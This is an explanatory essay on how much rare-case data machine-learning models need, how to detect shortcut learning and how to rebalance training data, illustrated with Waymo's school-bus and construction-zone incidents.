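Medical statisticians have developed their own methods for models that predict outcomes such as death in hospital. The oldest requires ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient who has the outcome and a predictor is a measurement such as age. A model with ten predictors then needs 100 events, or about 1,600 patients if 6.3% of patients die. The rule is sensibly based on the number of rare cases instead of the size of the whole dataset, but it doesn't account for how informative the predictors are. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, cite studies in which five events per predictor were enough and others that called for twenty.

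Richard Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with formulas for regression models, which combine the predictors in a weighted sum. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* sets out the three conditions their software checks. The first limits overfitting of the predictors' effects, the second limits how much better the model fits its own data than new data, and the third requires a precise estimate of the overall risk. Each condition gives a required number of examples, and researchers use the largest.

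The formula for the first condition is

n = k / ((S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S))

where k is the number of predictor parameters and R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes they explain. S is the shrinkage factor. A value of 0.9 means that the estimated effects should need to shrink by no more than about 10% to suit new patients. *Development and validation of a prognostic score for TIPS placement*, a study of patients having a liver procedure, used seven parameters, an R² of 0.1 and an S of 0.9. This gives 595 patients, of whom about 78 would die within a year at the expected rate of 13%. The study enrolled 925.

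Another of Riley's formulas sets a limit on the average gap between the predicted and true risks. In the form given by Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, it is

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 · ln p + 0.504 · ln k − ln m) / 0.544]

Here p is the share of patients with the outcome and m is the largest acceptable average gap. For ten predictors, a 6.3% death rate and a gap of 2 percentage points, n is 1,182. Halving the gap raises n to 4,225.

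Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues tested the formula in simulations based on the records of 217,216 heart patients. Logistic regression, which the formula was made for, met the 2-point target with 1,182 patients when the simulated outcomes followed a logistic model. Boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, generally needed two to three times the recommended number. Random forests, which average many separate trees, missed the target even with more than twelve times the recommended number.

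In one version of the simulations, pairs of predictors affected the risk jointly, which the simple regression model could not represent. This set a floor on the model's average gap, which fell only from 2.83 points with 1,182 patients to 2.35 with 15,105, so more patients of the same kind would hardly have helped.

These formulas can give far too small a sample when the outcome is very rare. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the other values stay the same, the second formula gives only 164 patients, with a 15% chance that any of them has the outcome. This happens because the formula's target allows an average error of 2 percentage points, and a model that gives everyone a risk of zero is already within 0.1 points of the truth on average. Engineers who use such a formula for rare scenes need a target for the rare group itself.

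Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish two criteria for sample size, which apply to any of these methods. The sample can be large enough that models reach the target performance on average, or large enough that a model reaches it with a stated probability, such as 80%, which they call assurance. A carmaker that collects only one dataset needs the second criterion, because under the first, many teams that collect the recommended amount will get an unlucky sample and a model that misses the target.

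The pmsims software estimates how many training examples are needed by generating artificial patients, training a model on them many times and checking how often it succeeds. In principle this works for any type of model, but the artificial data must resemble the real data in the ways that matter. If the real data contain a shortcut and the developers leave it out of the simulation, they will get an estimate for a problem without one.

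The estimate also depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For the case with ten predictors and a 6.3% death rate, the methods Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared gave estimates of between 200 and 6,000 patients for logistic regression. Two simulation tools using the same criterion gave 940 and 3,510. Machine learning models needed five to ten times as many patients on average. Many researchers do no such calculation. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues cite a review in which only 5 of 62 studies using machine learning justified their sample size, and *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* describes the same problem in its title.

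### Critical dataset size

A smooth curve can't be used to estimate how many examples are needed if the model improves suddenly. Some networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones for a long time, then abruptly learn the general rule. This change, called grokking, happens only above a critical dataset size.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) studied this in *When Data Falls Short*, using modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as on a clock. With a limit of 107, there are 11,449 possible pairs of numbers to add. A small transformer trained on 30% of the pairs eventually learned to add the rest. With 25% or less it did not, and at 20% it still failed after 30,000 training iterations. An engineer who measured the error at 5%, 10% and 20% would have seen no improvement and concluded that more data would not help, although increasing the share to 30%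 would have solved the problem.

When Singh and colleagues trained one model on addition with two different limits, it failed to generalise if either dataset was below its critical size, even when there was plenty of data for the other. The critical size for a task also depended on how the model was trained. A model could learn from only 20% of the pairs if it also learned from the outputs of a second model that had already mastered addition with a different limit.

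Model size matters too. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) kept the dataset fixed and increased the number of parameters. The smallest models learned neither the training data nor the rule, somewhat larger ones generalised straight away, and the largest memorised the training data first. A small model's learning curve may therefore have a different shape from that of the model developers intend to use.

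The length of training can also distort a learning curve. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) define the critical dataset size as the smallest size they tested at which accuracy on new examples reached a chosen level within 50,000 training updates. Their main task was to fill in a table of scores for comparing two short strings of DNA letters. Above the critical size, extra examples at first reduced the number of updates the model needed, but the number rose again for the largest datasets. Multiplication showed no such slowdown. If engineers give every subset the same number of updates, they may mistake unfinished training for a harmful effect of more data.

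### Counting varied examples

Every method so far treats n as a number of separate, equally informative examples, which frames of film are not. At 600 frames for each stop, 8,800 frames of stopped buses could come from just 15 encounters. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same encounter. If ρ is 0.9, the 8,800 frames are worth about 16 independent ones. Shamsutdinova and colleagues list this kind of clustering among the problems that current sample-size tools do not readily handle.

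The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks, so the engineers should count encounters here too. They should also put all the frames from each encounter in either the training or the test data. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training scenes, and the learning curve will fall much too fast.

Even separate encounters add little if they are all alike. Kruzel and Klein cite a 2021 study of medical data in which a classifier's performance depended more on how well the dataset represented the full range of cases than on its size. A learning curve measures performance only on the kinds of scene in its test set, so the engineers need test scenes from each situation on their list.

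### Varying the share of rare examples

The most direct approach is to train models with different shares of rare examples and see where the behaviour changes, as researchers did with the game-playing agents. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on language models in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies, each with facts such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. Then they tested whether the models could complete the facts.

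A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 invented people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% or less of the text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

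Longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model 16 times longer, until it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. They also used a power law to extrapolate the necessary training time from shares of 30% and above. At 25%, the model took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact reduces the average loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. When a fact is rare, the model can reduce the loss more by using the same capacity for web text. The theory predicts that larger models have a lower threshold. In one experiment, the threshold frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the model's size to the power of 1.15, so doubling the size would let a model learn facts about 2.2 times rarer.

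The percentages do not apply to school buses. Each biography was a separate fact to memorise, so a 30% share was spread over hundreds of thousands of facts, whereas the same rule applies to all stopped buses. However, Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when the model had to learn a procedure for calculating the slope of a line between two random points. The benefit of larger models may not apply to buses either. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with photographs, larger networks did worse on the rarest group, so engineers should run the test at the model size they intend to use.

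Suppose the engineers have 1.6 million training scenes, including 1,600 separate encounters with a stopped bus, none of which are in the test set. They can train with 100, 200, 400, 800 and all 1,600 of these encounters, replacing those left out with ordinary scenes to keep the total the same. Several runs at each level, with different random subsets and starting weights, would show how much the result depends on chance. If nearly every run with 800 or more meets the 2% target, the engineers have about twice as many bus scenes as they need for the kinds of encounter in the test set. If the runs with all 1,600 still miss it, the experiment shows only that the threshold, if there is one, is higher. The engineers then have to extrapolate or collect more bus scenes.

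## Checking whether a trained model has learned the wrong rule, and whether missing data is the cause

Suppose the engineers have trained their driving model on 60,000 scenes, 60 of which show a bus stopped for children. The model makes the right decision in 99.9% of new scenes, but it would get the same score by copying the cars ahead. The engineers need to find out which rule it has learned. If it has learned the wrong one, they also need to know whether more bus scenes would help, because faulty training or wrong labels can produce the same failure.

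### Accuracy on each group

The most direct check is worst-group accuracy. The engineers sort new scenes into groups, such as stopped buses with traffic driving past, and measure the model's accuracy on each. The scenes have to be new, since a large network can fit the few minority examples in its training data perfectly by memorising them, as Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.)

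Delzer and Bender compared ways of correcting models that rely on a shortcut when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. They kept the shortcut equally strong in the validation data, which developers set aside for choosing between models, so it contained few minority examples (those that don't fit the shortcut). They found the choice unreliable under these conditions. Papers that introduce new methods often use validation data with plenty of minority examples, which makes the choice easier than it usually is in practice.

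For example, suppose one model handles 80% of stopped buses correctly and another handles 60%. If the validation data contain five stopped buses and the models' errors are independent, the worse model has a 36% chance of scoring at least as well as the better one. With 100 stopped buses, the chance is about 0.1%.

Someone also has to identify the groups. Spectral Relevance Analysis, one tool for finding them, starts with heatmaps that show which parts of each image most influenced the model's decision. It then clusters similar heatmaps, and different clusters may correspond to different rules. Delzer and Bender found that it performed poorly with complex features and with very small minority groups, which engineers most need to find.

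### Changing one feature at a time

A more precise test changes one feature of a scene and keeps the rest the same. The engineers can film a school bus on a test track with its stop arm (the folding sign that tells drivers to stop) extended, once with other cars waiting and once with other cars driving past. The model should stop both times. If it stops only when the other cars do, it is relying on them.

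The engineers should also change features that ought to affect the decision. The table shows what three rules would do in four versions of the scene.

| Scene | Intended rule | Do as the other cars do | Stop for any school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm out, other cars waiting | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Arm out, other cars driving past | Stop | Drive on | Stop |
| Bus parked with its arm in, cars queuing in the next lane | Drive on | Stop | Stop |
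| Bus parked with its arm in, other cars driving past | Drive on | Drive on | Stop |

Each rule gives a different column of answers, so the engineers can use these four scenes to distinguish the three rules. They should repeat the scenes in several places that do not appear in the training data, since a model may have memorised a familiar track. They should also record the probability the model gives to each decision. If passing cars lower the probability of stopping from 0.99 to 0.55, the model still stops, but the cars influence its decision.

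Editing existing images is cheaper than filming new ones, but the edits can leave traces, and the model may react to those instead of the changed feature. As a control, the engineers can cut the bus out of an image, paste it back in the same place and check that the model's decision stays the same.

When nobody knows which feature to change, a program called a counterfactual explainer can look for one by altering an image as little as possible until the model's decision changes. Delzer and Bender give the example of a model that decides whether a person in a photograph is smiling. In one case the program altered the mouth so that the person smiled, which suggests that the model used the right feature. In another it left the mouth unchanged and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the model used a shortcut.

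A person then judges whether the right answer has changed in each altered image. Feedback accuracy is the share of altered images in which it has. If only 30 of 100 altered images really change from "not smiling" to "smiling", the feedback accuracy is 0.3, and the model probably relies on something other than the smile much of the time. The altered images have to stay realistic, because otherwise the program may find faint patterns of noise that change the model's decision without showing the engineers which features it normally uses.

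### Comparing several training runs

Engineers can also train the same network several times from different random starts and compare the results on rare cases. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen did this with 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Juneja and colleagues later linked such differences to separate basins of the loss surface.

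D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields in their 2020 work on underspecification. One of their examples used networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. Networks that differed only in their random seeds did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera not in the training data.

If ten copies of the driving model all score 99.9% overall but handle between 15% and 70% of new stopped buses correctly, the training data do not determine which rule the model learns. The test needs enough buses to distinguish real differences between copies from chance. If every copy had a 50% chance of getting any scene right, their scores would have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points with 20 test scenes and 1.6 points with 1,000.

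Agreement between the copies is harder to interpret. If the data contain no examples that distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule, and the shortcut is much simpler, all ten copies may learn the shortcut and fail in the same way.

### Finding the exceptions in the training data

The tests described so far require developers to know what the rare cases are. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a way to use the finished network to find them in the training data without group labels. Earlier methods looked for examples that a network got wrong early in training, but developers usually needed group labels to decide how early to look.

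Kumar's method relies on the idea that a network's answers change more easily on examples it has memorised than on those it classifies with a shared rule. Kumar blurred every training image enough to remove fine detail but keep coarse shapes and colours, then flagged the images on which the network changed its answer.

The test used Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird images in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 break this pattern. The method flagged about 70% of these exceptions, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Images that fit the pattern still made up 293 of the 462 flagged images because they were much more common.

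Kumar then retrained the network, giving the flagged images more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels determined the weights. These figures come from one dataset and one training run per method, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur.

If blurring an image changes the network's answer, that does not prove the network memorised the image. Blurring removes much of the bird but leaves the background, so a network that had learned to recognise birds by fine detail might also classify the blurred image by its background instead. Before retraining, Kumar's network correctly classified 57.3% of new waterbirds on land and 77.8% of new landbirds on water, so it had learned something about the birds. The method is therefore better at finding the exceptions than at showing how the network classifies them.

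If the same rates held for 10,000 driving scenes with ten stopped buses, the method would flag about seven of the buses and 640 ordinary scenes. The engineers could review those much faster than all 10,000.

### Tests for the cause

Suppose the checks show that the model handles only 40% of new stopped buses correctly. The engineers should replay the failures to confirm that the model made the wrong decision before they look for the cause in the model. In a real car, the fault could also lie in a sensor, other software or a person's instruction to the car.

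Next they should check the labels, because wrong labels make every later test misleading. Two people can independently relabel all 60 bus scenes in the training data. This check is especially important when the labels come from human driving, because drivers sometimes break the law. Education Week (2026) reports a survey-based estimate that drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year.

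The engineers can then run the remaining tests. Most results have more than one possible explanation.

| What the engineers find | Cause it points to | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the bus scenes in training but fails on new ones | Too few bus scenes, or too little variety among them | The new scenes differ in some other way, such as the type of camera |
| The model gets bus scenes wrong even in training | Training has stopped short of a better solution | Wrong labels, buses hidden from the camera, or a network too small for the task |
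| New starting points or longer training reduce the training loss and improve results on new buses | Training had stopped short of a better solution | Chance, if only one or two runs improve |
| New starting points give the same training loss but very different results on new buses | The data fit more than one rule | Too few test scenes to compare the runs |
| Extra bus scenes improve results on new buses | Too few bus scenes | Buses now make up a larger share of training, which can also help a stalled run |
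| Extra bus scenes make no difference | Something other than a shortage of such scenes | The total is still below a threshold, or the extra scenes are too similar to the old ones |
| An agent trained by reward meets stopped buses but never stops | Too little exploration | The agent stopped earlier in training, and the reward discouraged it |

The engineers have to calculate the training loss on the bus scenes separately, because these scenes barely affect the average loss. A loss of 2 on a bus scene means the model gives the right decision a probability of about 0.14, and a loss of 0.02 means a probability of 0.98.

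If the loss on the bus scenes is high, the engineers can train the same network on just those 60 scenes and 60 ordinary ones. If the network can't fit even these 120 scenes, they should suspect the labels, the images or the size of the network. If it can, the problem comes from learning the bus scenes together with all the others.

To check whether training missed a better solution, the engineers can take a copy of the network that handles buses well, perhaps because it trained on extra scenes, and continue training it on the original 60,000. If its loss on those scenes ends up lower than the failing model's, the first training run stopped short of a better solution. The failing model may have been at a local optimum or improving very slowly, and training it for longer can help to tell which. If the two losses are equal but only one model handles new buses, both rules fit the original data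 equally well.

When extra bus scenes help, another comparison can show why. The engineers train one model with 60 new bus scenes added and another with the original 60 duplicated, so that buses make up the same share of both datasets. If accuracy on new buses rises from 40% to 70% with the new scenes but only to 42% with the copies, the original data had too little variety. If both models reach 70%, the original scenes contained enough information but had too little influence on training.

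For an agent trained by reward, the designers can check the training records for how many episodes contained a stopped bus, how often the agent stopped behind it, and what reward it received for stopping. If no episode contained a bus, they have to add episodes that do. If the agent met 1,000 buses and never stopped, they can make it stop in some episodes and see whether it learns from the reward. If stopping earned less than driving on, they need to correct the reward.

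Several causes may be present at once. Correcting the labels could reveal that the remaining bus scenes are too few, so the engineers should repeat the tests after each fix.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off.

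Most of the known incidents happened in Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses record illegal passing. Texas officials had reported at least 19 by the time of Waymo's recall in December (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

Waymo explained the problem in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo car stopped or stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. Waymo wrote that the problem appeared only with this release.

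This account describes a fault in how the software weighed two duties after an update. It does not mention a shortage of training data, but it does not rule one out. If the new prediction method was learned from examples, they might have included too few buses waiting for children. The form's section for the cause is blank, and Waymo's explanation appears under the description of the defect.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo said its cars now did better than human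 drivers in these situations. The November incidents are weak evidence against the fix, since some could have involved cars that did not have it yet.

Later incidents are harder to explain that way. Education Week describes one on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove past a bus as a child prepared to cross the street. Violations continued after Waymo spent half a day collecting data on school buses, but the cars may still have lacked data. A few hours of recordings may add little variety, and they can't affect the cars until the company has used them to develop new software. The Austin total had reached at least 24 by the time Slashdot published *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, a summary of a report in The Verge.

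In one case, a person made the immediate error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on a road with no central divider. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and another car followed.

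The scene closely resembles the invented example in which every other car does the wrong thing, but the Waymo car stopped and requested help first rather than simply copying the others. More training data would not have corrected the assistant's answer, though a car that recognised the signals with more confidence might not have needed help. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the similar ones in Austin.

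In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, offers some support for suspecting the training data. He writes that he would expect rare situations with unusual rules to cause trouble for end-to-end machine learning, where one learned system handles everything from the sensor readings to the driving. For example, a stop sign on a school bus has a different meaning from one on a post. But he explicitly does not claim that this caused the incidents.

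According to Education Week, Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If so, examples of school buses are not scarce in absolute terms. However, the number of encounters does not show how many could distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, how Waymo labelled them or whether it used them in training.

Public evidence therefore does not establish that a shortage of training data caused the school-bus violations. It supports attributing some incidents to a faulty software change in the autumn of 2025 and a human error on 12 January, but leaves others unexplained. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for much of the evidence that could narrow down the cause. It requested the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had met, and video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. These records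 could show whether a car failed to recognise the bus, wrongly predicted what it would do, or recognised it and drove on anyway.

NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry is meant to determine their causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a witness records it and the authorities act.

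### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars have also driven into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted its freeway driving after each group of incidents, and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

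According to the recall notice, the cars wrongly put avoiding other hazards on the freeway first, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. If a car did not recognise the zone, its training data may have had too few examples of cones and closure signs. More pictures of cones would probably not help if the car recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard, because the fault would then be in its priorities. The engineers could tell the two faults apart by replaying each incident and checking whether the software had identified the zone before the car entered it.

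Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which can keep a car out of a zone its software would not recognise. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its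 markets* (2026) notes that the cars could still use ordinary streets.

The order makes it doubtful that the June remedy was enough, but it does not establish why the remedy might have been inadequate. The new software might have missed types of construction zone that were absent from its training data, or it might still have given other hazards too much weight. As with the school buses, the public evidence does not show that a shortage of training data was the cause.

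## Supplying or reweighting the missing examples

If the driving model fails because its data contain too few stopped buses, the engineers can record more, make better use of the 60 they have, or generate new ones by computer. New recordings add the most information but are slow to collect. The other two options are faster, but each depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Collecting more examples

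Suppose the engineers want 1,000 more scenes in which traffic drives past a stopped bus. If 1 scene in 1,000 is of this kind, they have to record about a million scenes at random. They can avoid most of the labelling by running a lightweight detector over the recordings and labelling only the scenes it flags. The table assumes a fleet that records 10,000 scenes a day, one minute of labelling per scene, and a detector that flags 80% of the bus scenes along with some ordinary ones.

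| Method | Scenes recorded | Days of recording | Scenes labelled | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 16,700 |
| Detector that flags 2% of ordinary scenes | 1,250,000 | 125 | 26,000 | 430 |
| Detector that flags 0.2% of ordinary scenes | 1,250,000 | 125 | 3,500 | 58 |

Even the worse detector reduces the labelling by 97%. But the bus scenes it misses are probably the hard ones, with the bus half hidden or in the dark, so the new data will contain too few of those. Checking for this means labelling unflagged scenes, and only about 1 in 4,900 of them contains such a bus. Finding ten would take about 49,000 labels, nearly twice as many as the search itself.

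In active learning, the model's outputs help determine which scenes people label. A common method picks the scenes where the model is least certain. This works badly when the model has learned a shortcut, because a model that copies the cars ahead may be 99.9% certain that it should drive past the bus. Engineers can instead pick scenes on which several copies of the model disagree, but that fails if every copy has learned the same shortcut.

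Researchers can also search for rare scenes without using the model's certainty. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) used a language model to extract the elements of each driving scene from written descriptions, then scored each element by its rarity. This score is usually the logarithm of the total number of scenes divided by the number that contain the element. With natural logarithms, an element found in 1 scene in 1,000 scores 6.9, and one found in half of them scores 0.7. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and selected 1,000 for a test set. The method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance to look for buses, but it can find only what the descriptions mention. If they leave out the stop arm, a stopped bus scores no higher than a moving one.

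Companies with cars on the road can also search their fleets' records for poor driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a program called the Critic that does this automatically. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events and trains on that. The search can uncover situations that nobody listed, but only after a car has handled them badly. Waymo builds the Critic, its simulator and its driving software on the same model, so a gap in that model could affect all three.

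The most direct method is to send cars to where the buses are. If ten cars each recorded ten suitable scenes a day, they would collect 1,000 in ten days, but from only a few routes. Waymo did something similar with the Austin school district, recording buses with various light patterns and in various conditions. A spokesperson told The Independent that the company had seen "material improvement" in its cars' performance. Waymo had also changed its software, so it is unclear how much the recordings helped.

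### Giving rare examples more weight

While they wait for new recordings, the engineers can give their 60 bus scenes as much influence as the 59,940 ordinary ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways of balancing a dataset. Subsetting discards common examples, here leaving 60 scenes of each kind. Upsampling, also called oversampling, draws each bus scene 999 times as often as an ordinary one. Upweighting, or reweighting, multiplies the loss on each bus scene by 999.

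Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, but individual training steps differ. With upweighting and random batches of 64 scenes, only about 6% of batches contain a bus, and those batches produce very large steps. With upsampling, about half of every batch shows buses, all drawn from the same 60 examples.

None of these methods is best on every dataset. Hill and colleagues cite earlier experiments that balanced the number of examples with each label. Subsetting substantially reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while the other two methods substantially reduced it on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

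Large networks have a more basic problem with weights. If wᵢ is the weight of example i, training minimises

(1/n) · [w₁ · ℓ₁ + w₂ · ℓ₂ + … + wₙ · ℓₙ]

A network that fits every example has a loss close to zero on each, so the total is also close to zero however the examples are weighted. The weighting affects how training proceeds, but the total loss is nearly the same whether the network has memorised the buses or learned the rule. If the network gives the right decision on a memorised bus scene a probability of 0.99999, the gradient with respect to its output has a size of 0.00001, and multiplying by 999 raises this to only 0.01. This helps to explain why reweighting failed in the large networks that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the celebrity photographs.

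Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the overall average:

minimise over θ the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_G(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, and G is the number of groups. In practice, the program gives each group a weight. After each step, it multiplies that weight by e^(η·L_g), where η controls the speed of adjustment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If buses and ordinary scenes start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 0.05, and η is 0.1, the buses have 88% of the weight after ten steps.

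Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang applied group DRO to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020). It failed when the networks fitted all their training data, because the loss on the worst group was then also close to zero. It worked much better when they strongly penalised large weights or stopped training early, which kept the networks from memorising every exception.

Group DRO also requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and it is sensitive to labelling errors in small groups. If several of the 60 bus scenes have the wrong label, the loss on buses stays high, and training puts more and more weight on the mislabelled scenes.

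### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network makes a decision by combining the features that earlier layers computed. A driving model that copies other cars may still detect an extended stop arm but give it too little weight. Engineers can freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the last one, using a balanced set of scenes held out from the original training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that this simple procedure could match or beat methods that need much more computation.

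Retraining only the last layer on held-out scenes can succeed where reweighting fails because the network has not memorised those scenes. It also changes far fewer parameters. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last layer has about 4,000 of the roughly 24 million parameters when there are two possible answers. But 4,000 parameters are still enough to memorise a few dozen scenes, so the engineers need a penalty on large weights and as many held-out buses as they can spare. They have only 60 buses, and the earlier layers cannot learn from any that are held out.

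Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues investigated why, using two image datasets and two text datasets. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely matched that of a whole network trained on data with the same balance. The gain therefore comes mainly from the better balance, which can be applied to the last layer with little compute.

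The method cannot supply features that the earlier layers never learned. If the original data had no stopped buses, the network may not detect stop arms at all. The engineers can check by training a simple classifier on the frozen features to tell extended stop arms from folded ones. If the classifier fails on new scenes, they probably need to retrain more of the network on more data.

### Rebalancing without group labels

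Often nobody has labelled the groups, or even knows what the shortcut is. A program then has to estimate which examples the shortcut fails on, as Kumar's blurring test does. Two methods from 2026 do this in different ways.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) first trains a network to rely on the shortcut as much as possible, by giving more weight after each pass through the data to the examples that are already easy for it. It then trains a second network whose output is combined with the first one's, so that the second gains little by learning the same shortcut. An example's average training loss in the first network is used to estimate how hard the shortcut is to learn from that example, and its average loss in the second is used to estimate the same for the intended feature. The method keeps mostly examples that were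 hard for the first network and uses the second score to choose the rest.

An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of the data did better on the worst group than one trained on all of it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.2% to 91.9%, though average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On a set of coloured digits where the shortcut was right 99.5% of the time, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%. The method relies on networks learning the shortcut before the intended feature. It could also select mislabelled examples along with useful exceptions, since both are hard for the first network. That matters for the driving data, which may contain as many wrong labels as stopped buses.

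Training on a small selected subset can easily make a model rely more on a shortcut. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five ways of scoring examples and five ways of choosing among them on ten datasets. With 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 58.2% for a random selection, 30.2% for the easiest examples by one common difficulty score, and 74.6% for the hardest. The easiest images were mostly those that fitted the shortcut. On CelebA the order was reversed, with 79.0% for the easiest and 38.3% for the hardest.

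Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that a less biased subset does not reliably produce a better model. When subsets were very small, choosing the hardest examples gave the weakest shortcut but often led to poor worst-group accuracy. Even when the groups were balanced, choosing the hardest examples within each group did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. The hardest examples can include wrong labels and images too unusual for a model to learn the general rule from. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in some cases.

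The second method from 2026 compares how several networks arrange the same examples. It extends a 2025 method called NSF, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, based on a simple observation. If a network relies heavily on the background, its features for a waterbird on land lie closer to those of the average landbird than to those of the average waterbird. NSF treats such images as probable exceptions. In the paper's simplified model, this separates the two groups correctly if

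(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

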